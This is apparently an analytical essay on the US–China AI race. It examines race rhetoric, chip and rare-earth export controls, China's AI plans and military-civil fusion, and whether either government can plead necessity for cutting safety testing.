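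None of these steps set up a government programme to build superintelligence, so the United States cannot have provoked China by running one. A Chinese analyst might still have concluded, mistakenly but not unreasonably, that these steps and the spending of American companies were all part of such a programme. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI. An official commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for the same goal. The president then invoked the Manhattan Project himself and gave the work to a department whose laboratories design America's nuclear weapons.

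### Whether a national race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the premises of the proposed project but concludes that every state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. It also argues that winning the race would not be enough, because the winner would have to avoid a war on the way, keep control of the system once it existed, and prevent the people running it from seizing power at home.

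They argue that a race brings a serious risk of war unless rivals are unaware of the stakes, cannot detect the project or believe they can still win. But advocates of racing already assume that governments know the stakes, and a project that needs enormous data centres could hardly stay secret. If a rival believes it can still win, it must be close behind, so the United States might lose.

If superintelligence were decisive, a country that expected to lose the race would have to strike before the system was finished, because it could not deter the winner afterwards. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. They think supporters of an American project have given Beijing and Moscow reason to worry. In a 2024 essay, for example, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve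 "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the Soviet collapse, which left America without an equal.

Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, though they do not estimate how likely a superintelligence is to escape control. People who favour racing mostly accept that such a system would threaten its builder. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) compares writers who want a country to dominate through superintelligence with writers who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction. Both groups think humans could not control a superintelligence with goals of its own, but they disagree about whether researchers can solve that problem in time.

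Aschenbrenner had argued for racing because a long lead would leave time for safety. He wrote that a country only two months ahead of its rival would have no margin for safety and would rush forward out of fear, while a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. He also wanted to use the lead to end the race. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules against the spread of the technology. He thought an earlier treaty was fanciful, because either side could break it and pull ahead very quickly.

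A lead does bring some benefit. Suppose Northland is 36 months away from an AI that could build superintelligence by itself, Southland is 48 months away, and neither is hurrying. Northland then starts a crash programme that cuts its time to 24 months. If Southland doesn't react, Northland's lead doubles from 12 months to 24.

But Southland still gets there in month 48, so Northland has no more time to make the technology safe before Southland has it too. Northland does get to work with the new AI for one more year of that time. Aschenbrenner would value this highly, because he expected advanced AI to do much of the safety research. Someone who doubts that such an AI could be trusted with that research would rather have spent the year preparing for its arrival.

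Suppose instead that Southland responds with its own crash programme and also cuts its time by a third. It now arrives in month 32, so Northland's lead is 8 months, down from 12 when neither country was hurrying, and both have the technology at least a year sooner. Northland's lead grows only if Southland cuts its schedule by less than a quarter. These numbers are invented, but a country that wants a lead in order to be safe clearly has a strong interest in not prompting its rival to speed up, so announcing a national race is a strange choice. Aschenbrenner's answer is that China will speed up whatever America does, so the peaceful 12-month lead was never going to last.

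Even without a Chinese crash programme, a two-year lead would be unusual. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of seven months, and Trump estimated a lead of about a year. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project partly because he thought American laboratories guarded their secrets badly. Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks Chinese laboratories could follow closely even if American ones reached superintelligence, much as the United States lost its monopoly on the bomb.

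The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted from 1945 to 1949 (AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, 2025). It is also a precedent for offering a rival terms from a position of strength. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its advantage until the system was working. The Soviets tested their own bomb three years later.

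Superintelligence might give a far more decisive lead than a handful of atomic bombs did, and Aschenbrenner's offer would come only when China was sure to lose. But by Katzke and Futerman's argument, that is when China would be most tempted to attack. China would also have little reason to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be too powerful for anyone to make it keep that promise.

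Whoever is ahead would also have to be willing to use the lead for safety work. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers. A company that stops to test its systems may be a year ahead of China and still fall behind an American competitor. Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge into the national effort, which would have removed that pressure. The government never created the project, so the United States has competition between companies and talk of a race with China, but not the arrangement that was supposed to let the leader slow down. A president who tells voters that second place would be a disaster also has little incentive to give up several months of the country's lead.

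In *Racing Toward Clarity*, a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between nuclear powers more stable, which is nearly the opposite of Katzke and Futerman's view. If the greatest danger comes from not knowing what a rival's AI can do, a shorter period of uncertainty is better. But clarity is less reassuring if it shows that one country is about to lose everything.

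The trap applies only to people who think superintelligence would be decisive, so it does not apply to officials who consider AGI a distraction. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But officials who dismiss AGI have a weaker plea of necessity. If nobody is about to gain a decisive advantage, falling a year behind China would be harmful but not fatal, and it is hard to see how that would justify reckless development.

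### How words can create danger

Talk of a race could make a race more dangerous by frightening the rival. In the example of Northland and Southland, each country's choice depended on how likely it thought the other was to race and on what it expected to gain by racing alone. When an American president announces a race for dominance, Chinese leaders may raise both estimates. Chinese officials have to guess which of several possible motives, some of them defensive, matter most in a chip ban, but they do not have to guess when the White House says that it wants global dominance.

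Race talk can also make restraint politically harder at home. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that everyone in Washington knows mentioning China will get almost any proposal through. Mentioning China can also stop proposals for restraint. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

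Cooperation was still possible. The following week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, and in September their presidents agreed to a dialogue. This was probably less politically risky for Trump than it would have been for Sanders, since few people suspect Trump of weakness towards China.

The third danger is that a race becomes a reason to drop regulation. Lawfare reports that Vice President Vance has warned that if America paused AI development to work on safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the military to adopt AI more widely, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems not doing what humans want. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China by innovating faster,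 not by burdening AI developers with rules.

Dropping the rule then adds to the danger. If Washington abandons a safety test because of China, American companies can release their systems sooner. Chinese officials see their rival speeding up and can make the same argument against their own safety rules.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh worried that the language of a race could encourage companies and governments to cut corners on safety. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays by British experts, argues that the race frame matters politically more because it can be self-fulfilling than because it is accurate.

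### Who promoted the race frame

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper from May 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that the United States and China are racing to build AI that would give one of them lasting dominance. He compared American claims about this race with the evidence of what China was doing, and looked at who was promoting those claims and who benefited from them. He called the idea of such a race a dangerous fiction because it misdescribes China and because people who believe it may make it come true.

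In a later article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke sharpened this argument, writing that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. Their evidence about China comes mainly from published policies and the views of Beijing's advisers, neither of which would reveal a secret programme. Such a programme would need a great deal of computing power in one place, however, and Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power.

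On the American side, *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026) traces how technology companies used the race with China to win particular policies. Lu's article for Transformer, based largely on the paper, follows the race argument through congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, submissions to the government and the careers of officials. She dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

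| Who used the argument | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2017 | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2018 | No restrictions on American work in areas such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Early 2020s | More Pentagon spending on AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | Defeat of a California bill on safety testing |
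| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2024–25 | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Looser controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules |
| American Edge Project | 2025 | No patchwork of state AI laws |

The *New Yorker* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy the company proposed.

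Anthropic cited the race to argue for chip controls and Nvidia cited it to argue against them, so a government that saw AI development as a race was not committed to one policy. But in the cases in the table, nobody cited the race to argue that American companies should slow down.

Lu's evidence shows that companies used the argument and that some of them got what they wanted, but not that the argument persuaded anyone. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI won large contracts. However, the release of ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine would have made generals more interested in AI even if no company had mentioned China. California's governor vetoed the safety-testing bill in September 2024, but the reason he gave was that it applied only to the largest models, whatever they were used for.

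Lu accepts that some of these people sincerely believe in the race. She also describes a different group of promoters in the Biden years, many of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They included researchers at RAND and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, both of which received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. They believed that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would let whoever built it first dominate. Lu's article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, an outlet that now criticises the strategy these people helped to shape.

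Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had brought every private conversation about AI back to China. Under the objection, companies' claims count against the United States mainly if officials adopted them, and officials in both administrations did. The AI Now Institute calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others.

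Abiri, who takes the race as given, judges the effects of deregulation over three periods borrowed from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, he thinks, deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and machine-generated disinformation. In the medium term, it lets modestly funded groups get help making biological weapons. In the long term, it removes the tools governments would need to keep AGI under human control. If China and the United States both deregulate, each becomes less safe, which he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

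Abiri's case is persuasive on biological weapons, because a government that allows its companies to release dangerous systems also arms its own enemies. His claim that good rules need not slow companies down is less secure. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and carmakers had years to adapt to those. An AI company that replaces its leading model every few months might lose more from a three-month test.

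### Whether Beijing was listening

The best direct evidence comes from Shanghai in July 2025, where Sacks was attending the World AI Conference when the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan, with its opening line about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is a secondhand remark from one unnamed person, but it fits Glaser's point that a threat can strengthen a rival's hawks. American talk may therefore have made restraint harder in China as well as in the United States.

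Senior Chinese officials have responded publicly to rivalry over AI but have seldom addressed the idea that it is a race. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a disaster that everyone could see coming. Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI at the Shanghai conference, three days after the American plan appeared, and called for global solidarity. The contrast with the American plan suited Beijing well, but Chinese officials could not have written theirs in three days, and Xi had announced an initiative on the same theme in 2023.

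Xi gave the keynote at the 2026 conference, and the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* highlight his line about "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese officials have used that phrase for years to complain about American actions, mostly export controls and other trade restrictions. American speeches about winning probably matter less to Xi than Nvidia's export licences.

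Chinese policy did not visibly change direction in response to the American plan. A month after the plan appeared, the Chinese government published its AI+ Initiative, a programme for spreading AI through the economy that does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. These would be odd documents for Chinese leaders to publish if American talk had persuaded them that the winner of the race would rule the world, unless they were hiding their real plans. Trump has described Xi as keenly interested in superintelligence, which suggests otherwise, but his account leaves the source of that interest unclear.

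Triolo, the consultant who thinks chip controls helped Chinese toolmakers, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict and prevent any global framework for AI safety. He criticises the whole approach, especially the attempt to slow down Chinese companies, and not just the language of a race. The effect of that language is hard to separate from the effect of the export controls, which Beijing would have resented even if American officials had announced them in milder terms.

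### The reply that the contest is real

People who use the race frame can reply that they did not invent the rivalry. By Lu's own account, American fears began with a Chinese plan to lead the world. Ferguson treats the contest between the superpowers as a fact. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticizes the American strategy but agrees that the competition and the risks are real. Even if Americans had never given speeches about winning, Chinese leaders could have inferred from the chip controls, the data centre spending and the Pentagon's contracts that the United States was competing with them.

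This is a strong reply where fear is concerned. Leaders say warlike things to please their own voters, and other governments know it. A state that wanted only safety might boast of coming dominance during an election, and a state planning to dominate might keep quiet, so a rival learns little from the boast. Kydd's argument that a gesture of restraint reassures nobody unless it carries some risk also applies, roughly, to threats that carry no risk.

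But American statements may matter more on important questions that the visible facts leave open. Satellite imagery cannot show Chinese leaders whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain lasting dominance. Experts disagree about this, and so did the officials who advised Trump and Biden. The Americans who say that the winner would take everything include the heads of the companies closest to building the technology, so their opinion carries some weight in Beijing. The Chinese government also cannot observe whether the United States would accept a limit on its own AI if China accepted one too. It has to infer this partly from what American leaders say, and a president's promise that America will always lead suggests that it would not.

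The reply also does little to defend the effects of the race frame inside the United States. Two countries can compete hard without a finish line, a single winner or a prize for arriving a month early, and these added ideas make a safety test look like a gift to China. Wang doubts that the contest has a clear end point. Graylin objects to the conclusion that maximum speed and maximum denial of chips are the only rational strategy. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades and negotiated limits on nuclear tests and missiles during much of that time. Agreement might have been much harder if both governments had been telling their citizens that one side was about to win for good.

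## What Beijing contributed

Beijing announced in July 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI, nine months before Washington cut off ZTE and five years before the main US chip controls. Americans who favour racing can argue from this that China was already racing and that later US actions cannot have started the race. But a government can want to lead an industry without being willing to take reckless risks to do so. China's contribution to the race depends on what its plans committed it to and how far they alarmed Washington.

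### The plans of 2015 and 2017

The first plan to cause alarm was Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme to modernise manufacturing that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in May 2015. It covered ten industries and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2025. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, lists the plan's methods as explicit targets, subsidies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. Kot thinks the plan was partly defensive, because China wanted to remove bottlenecks that Western countries could use against it.

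In October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence said that the Communist Party wanted to use Made in China 2025 to control 90 per cent of the world's most advanced industries, including AI. The plan's main target concerned what Chinese factories bought, although a later technical roadmap set some goals for shares of world markets. Premier Li Keqiang left the slogan out of his annual report in March 2019, but the subsidies continued. By Kydd's reasoning, this omission could not have reassured anybody, because Beijing gave up almost nothing by making it.

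The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), set goals in three stages. China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan called for China to build a "first-mover advantage" and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. It also acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and original theory, and promised laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025. China now has rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but no comprehensive AI law.

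Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took the timetable almost as a forecast. He told a Washington audience in November 2017 that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better than the Americans by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. He later chaired the national commission that advised Congress on AI. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and notes that Chinese models still trailed in evaluations over the past year. Schmidt was therefore wrong about 2025, at least for the leading models.

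The plan may have done more to frighten Americans than to advance Chinese AI. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes driverless car projects, chatbot start-ups and AI-taught English classes, signs of a private boom alongside the new official interest. The boom would probably have continued without the plan, though perhaps with less money from local governments.

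On 31 October 2018, Xi put his own authority behind AI by devoting a study session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, to it. He described AI as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition and told officials to secure core technologies for China. By then the United States had nearly bankrupted ZTE and imposed tariffs, so the speech could reflect either the 2017 plan or American pressure. Gregory Allen, an American defence analyst, concluded a few months later that Xi considered leadership in AI critical to military and economic power, but he also found that Chinese officials were worried about an AI arms race.

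### Did AlphaGo prompt the 2017 plan?

Some writers argue that the 2017 plan was a response to the West. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the match had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. In October and December 2016, the Obama White House published three reports on AI. The Chinese plan seems to refer to such documents when it says that developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy and issuing plans for it.

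The dates support only part of this claim. China issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016, after the match but before the American reports, and according to Kot, Made in China 2025 had included AI a year earlier. The match and the reports probably turned an existing industrial interest into a higher-ranking national strategy.

Even if the claim were wholly true, it would give China little defence. DeepMind's victory in a board game threatened nobody, and a country cannot call a foreign company's success a provocation. The American reports dealt largely with research funding, jobs and public services. One noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles mentioning deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo. Officials in each country were therefore partly responding to progress in the other.

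The Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy from around 2014, is a better candidate for provocation. Kot notes that some writers date the AI competition from it, because it aimed to widen America's technological lead over Russia and China to offset their growing military strength. A Chinese planner in 2017 could reasonably have seen it as a military threat.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies, researchers and capital to strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and of passing military technology to civilians. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, used the phrase in 2007. Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2016 and in January 2017 created a central commission to run it.

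According to Kot, the policy grew out of the PLA's study of the 1991 Gulf War, which convinced Chinese commanders that precision weapons and information technology now decided wars. China's state arms makers could not supply all of this technology themselves. By the 2000s, civilian firms were more inventive than the state arms makers and could buy foreign components that Western governments would not sell to the PLA.

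The same thinking led the PLA to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps to find targets, plan operations and control unmanned weapons. In 2016 a PLA scholar, Chen Hanghui, imagined a battlefield "singularity" at which human minds could no longer keep up with machines. The government's 2019 defence white paper adopted the idea of intelligentized warfare in general terms. None of this committed China to a particular weapon or budget, but BIS took it seriously and justified the October 2022 chip controls partly by the need to keep China from improving "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making".

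Military-civil fusion has been uneven. Kot cites official figures showing that fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian firms took part in military production in 2016. But researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020 and found that private technology companies made up 61 per cent of the 273 known suppliers. Most of these companies were small, and two-thirds had been founded since 2010.

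### How the blurring of firms shaped American controls

Kot's main argument concerns distinguishability, or how easily a state can tell a rival's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. Most writers on the subject look at the technology itself. A chip that trains a chatbot can also run weapons simulations, so it is hard to know how a buyer will use it. Kot also considers how far the buyer's country requires private firms to serve the state and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. Foreign officials who cannot tell civilian firms from military ones have to guess, and when they are frightened they usually assume the worst.

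American export policy in the 1990s relied on telling China's civilian buyers from its military ones. A 1996 rule let civilian buyers import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, a measure of theoretical speed, without a licence, but set the limit for military buyers at 2,000. The distinction seemed workable because market reforms were expanding private business and giving state firms more independent managers. Kot thinks American officials were also overconfident, since Chinese leaders had said repeatedly that they did not intend to copy Western capitalism. In 2020, about 98 per cent of the $22.6 billion in American exports to China involving controlled dual-use technology still went without a licence.

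Xi made the distinction between private companies and the state harder to believe. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The party has pressed private companies to set up and fund party cells. State bodies have bought "golden shares" of about 1 per cent in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. These shares can bring board seats and a say in decisions. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, concluded that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state".

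Kot counted the Chinese organisations on the Entity List and sorted them by the reason that the US government gave for listing them.

| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the Chinese military | 132 | 712 |
| Diverting goods to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diverting goods elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |

The military listings account for two-thirds of the increase, and the U.S. government cited military-civil fusion for 175 Chinese companies. Kot argues that officials then gave up judging firms one by one because the list could never keep pace with a policy meant to involve the whole economy. The October 2022 rule covered the whole country, and BIS cited military-civil fusion when it extended the rule a year later.

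This is the best evidence that Beijing helped bring the chip controls on itself, but Kot cautions that a general fear of China could have produced both the controls and the belief that every Chinese firm serves the army. That fear would also explain why the two countries fought over goods with no military use. Kot studied a single case and could find no period with the same hostility but a clearer line between civilian and military firms, so he could not separate the two explanations.

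Huawei does not fit the theory well. Kot notes that Washington's main official reason for listing it in 2019 was that it had violated sanctions on Iran, and that the Trump administration also wanted leverage in trade talks. Sullivan's stated goal in 2022, to keep as large a lead as possible, would have justified broad controls even if every Chinese firm had been plainly civilian. American officials also sometimes misjudged companies. The Pentagon labelled the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company, then removed it from the list after Xiaomi sued.

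Kot acknowledges that he left out how Beijing sees American firms. Chinese planners modelled military-civil fusion partly on the Pentagon's close ties with American industry, so they may find American companies just as hard to classify. The line between civilian and military technology had also begun to blur before Xi. Kot writes that the arms embargo the United States and Europe imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen killings made the PLA rely more on Western commercial technology. Xi's choice of fusion therefore deepened an ambiguity that the embargo had encouraged.

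### The rare-earth controls

China made its clearest use of American methods on 9 October 2025, when it announced new export rules for rare earths, metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. Under the rules, a company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export many products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Beijing would generally refuse licences for foreign militaries, and would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

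The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called Beijing's rules a "global supply chain power grab", and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Ten days before the rules, on 29 September, BIS had extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by firms already on it, which covered thousands more Chinese businesses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each side suspended its new rules for a year.

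In this case a threat seems to have restrained the United States, at least for a time, as Jervis's deterrence model predicts when a rival meets firmness. But China's April 2025 controls on seven rare earths had already pushed Americans to look for other suppliers. In July the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. Chinese chipmakers reacted in much the same way when they stopped trusting American toolmakers.

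The rare-earth rules contributed to the race by showing Washington that China could delay the US chip supply, which gives American officials one more reason to fear falling behind. The rules did not commit China to building more powerful AI.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues doubted, based on public evidence, that China was racing to superintelligence. They did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they found little sign that Beijing was trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They added that Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls suggested that the United States had not raced consistently either.

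At the Politburo's second session on AI, in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for the "new type of whole-nation" approach, in which the state directs companies and markets towards strategic goals. In October 2025 the party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as chips and basic software, and urged China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI. The final plan was milder on general AI, promising only to explore ways of developing it. Reuters nevertheless reported the plan in March 2026 as a step up in a "high stakes" technology race with the United States.

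Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, told its annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty and that the final goal was superintelligence. He also said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised for AI and cloud computing over three years. Alibaba rents out computing power, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict high demand for it.

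jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects newer evidence. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but do not yet take seriously an AI far beyond human ability. Wu's speech doesn't fit that impression, unless it was only marketing. But a company that automates its own research could start down the road to superintelligence whether or not its managers believe in it.

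Official interest has grown too. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on such a risk in a Chinese outlet of that authority. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as only the journal's own opinion. Still, it suggests that people near the top of the party have begun to think about superintelligence, and that at least some of them see it as dangerous as well as valuable. After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen three days later, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but the short Chinese account of the meeting gives little further detail.

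Leading Chinese advisers do not want to slow down AI development. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, another senior adviser, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Neither argued that China had to hurry because of the United States. On this evidence, China may be developing AI quickly for its own reasons without racing anyone, and some of that speed would remain if American pressure stopped.

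Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a more hostile view of Beijing in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They believe that Beijing wants to overturn the existing world order and supports AI treaties because it would cheat while the United States complied. They also think China knows it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite China's record on trade agreements as evidence, but trade deals are not a close parallel to a treaty against a technology that could escape everyone's control.

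Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay is also weak evidence against Dodge and Hochberg's theory. A government that wanted only to hold back the leader should have welcomed an American executive's call for American companies to slow down, but the foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The evidence is weak because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales, which would have been enough to annoy Beijing.

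Rendall and colleagues' judgement still looks right for the Chinese state, but it is less certain for Chinese companies than it was a year ago. The main uncertainty is how long the state and the companies will differ. If Zhipu or Alibaba came close to automating AI research, the government could quickly take over the work through the party cells and golden shares it already has.

### China's plea of compulsion

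China also pleads necessity, arguing that American containment forces it to rely on itself. Xi told political advisers in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Some Chinese commentators now see American arguments for caution about AI as part of that containment. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a *Global Times* article, cites Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to hold China back.

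China's plea is stronger than Trump's on one condition of necessity, because the danger it cites has already happened. Chinese companies lost access to the best chips in October 2022, whereas Trump fears losing a lead that he says America still has.

Most of what China defends as a response to American pressure, such as building its own chip factories, wrongs nobody and so needs no plea of necessity. China would need the plea for conduct that endangers or harms others, such as releasing powerful AI with too few checks, but there is little conduct of that kind for American pressure to explain. Since August 2023 China has required security assessments for many generative AI services open to the public. The assessments concentrate on political content, but Beijing has not cited American pressure as a reason to abolish them.

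The timing also weakens the plea, since China's chip fund, Made in China 2025 and the 2017 AI plan all came before the United States moved against ZTE in 2018. Beijing can answer that it had reason to worry earlier. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, showed in March 2014 that American spies had broken into Huawei's servers. That is a fair reason for wanting Chinese equipment in Chinese networks, but it hardly explains a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American pressure better explains China's urgency after 2018 than its original ambition.

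Beijing also had alternatives. It could have made its civilian firms easier to recognise by letting American inspectors check how they used imported goods. In December 2022 BIS removed some two dozen Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers after the Chinese commerce ministry cooperated with such checks. But inspections would not have lifted the countrywide rule issued two months earlier, and Sullivan had named no concession that would. Beijing can therefore fairly say that openness would not have ended the restrictions on advanced chips.

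Of China's actions, its rare-earth export controls most need an excuse. In 2014 the WTO ruled against earlier Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports. China imposed the April 2025 controls in response to American tariffs, but they also hurt companies from countries that had imposed no such tariffs. Suzuki reportedly had to stop making its Swift in Japan because of a parts shortage. Even if the United States left China no choice but to respond, it did not force China to do so in a way that hurt a Japanese carmaker.

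## Would the race have happened anyway?

Washington's best defence is that China's ambitions in AI are older than most of the American pressure on it. If Beijing would have raced whatever the United States did, then chip controls and speeches about dominance made no difference to whether there was a race, and the United States did not create the emergency. Beijing can use the same defence, because American companies were spending heavily on AI before China published its 2017 plan and would presumably have continued without it.

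The defence relies on a counterfactual test of whether the danger would still have arisen without the state's conduct, if everything else had stayed the same. Courts apply much the same test when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness.

The but-for test fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Each person can truthfully say the house would have burned without him, so neither is responsible under the test. American courts have generally rejected that result and asked instead whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss. By the same reasoning, if American pressure and Chinese ambition would each have been enough to start an AI race, neither government can excuse itself by pointing to the other cause.

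### What a contribution can change

A state's conduct might have changed whether its rival raced at all, how fast the rival went, or how many safeguards the rival kept. People who object that the race was coming anyway usually overlook the last two, because they treat the danger as something that either exists or doesn't.

Suppose the woman whose garden bonfire burned down her house would have lost it anyway, because her lodger had left a candle under the curtains that would have set it alight two hours later. By then she would have been at work, and nobody would have needed to break the neighbour's door to get out.

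The same can happen with speed. Suppose Northland needs 30 months to build a powerful AI system and 12 more to test it, so it will finish in month 42. Southland is racing for its own reasons and will finish in month 48, so Northland can test in full and still be first. Then Northland provokes Southland into speeding up, and Southland's date moves to month 36. Northland must now cut its testing to less than six months to finish first. Its ministers can truthfully say that Southland would have raced anyway, but Northland had no need to cut testing until it provoked Southland. Northland therefore created the whole emergency that it pleads as its reason for cutting the tests.

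If Southland would have finished in month 39 anyway, Northland would have lost about three months of testing even without its provocation, which caused the loss of the other three. Its earlier conduct would then count against its plea for roughly half of the lost testing.

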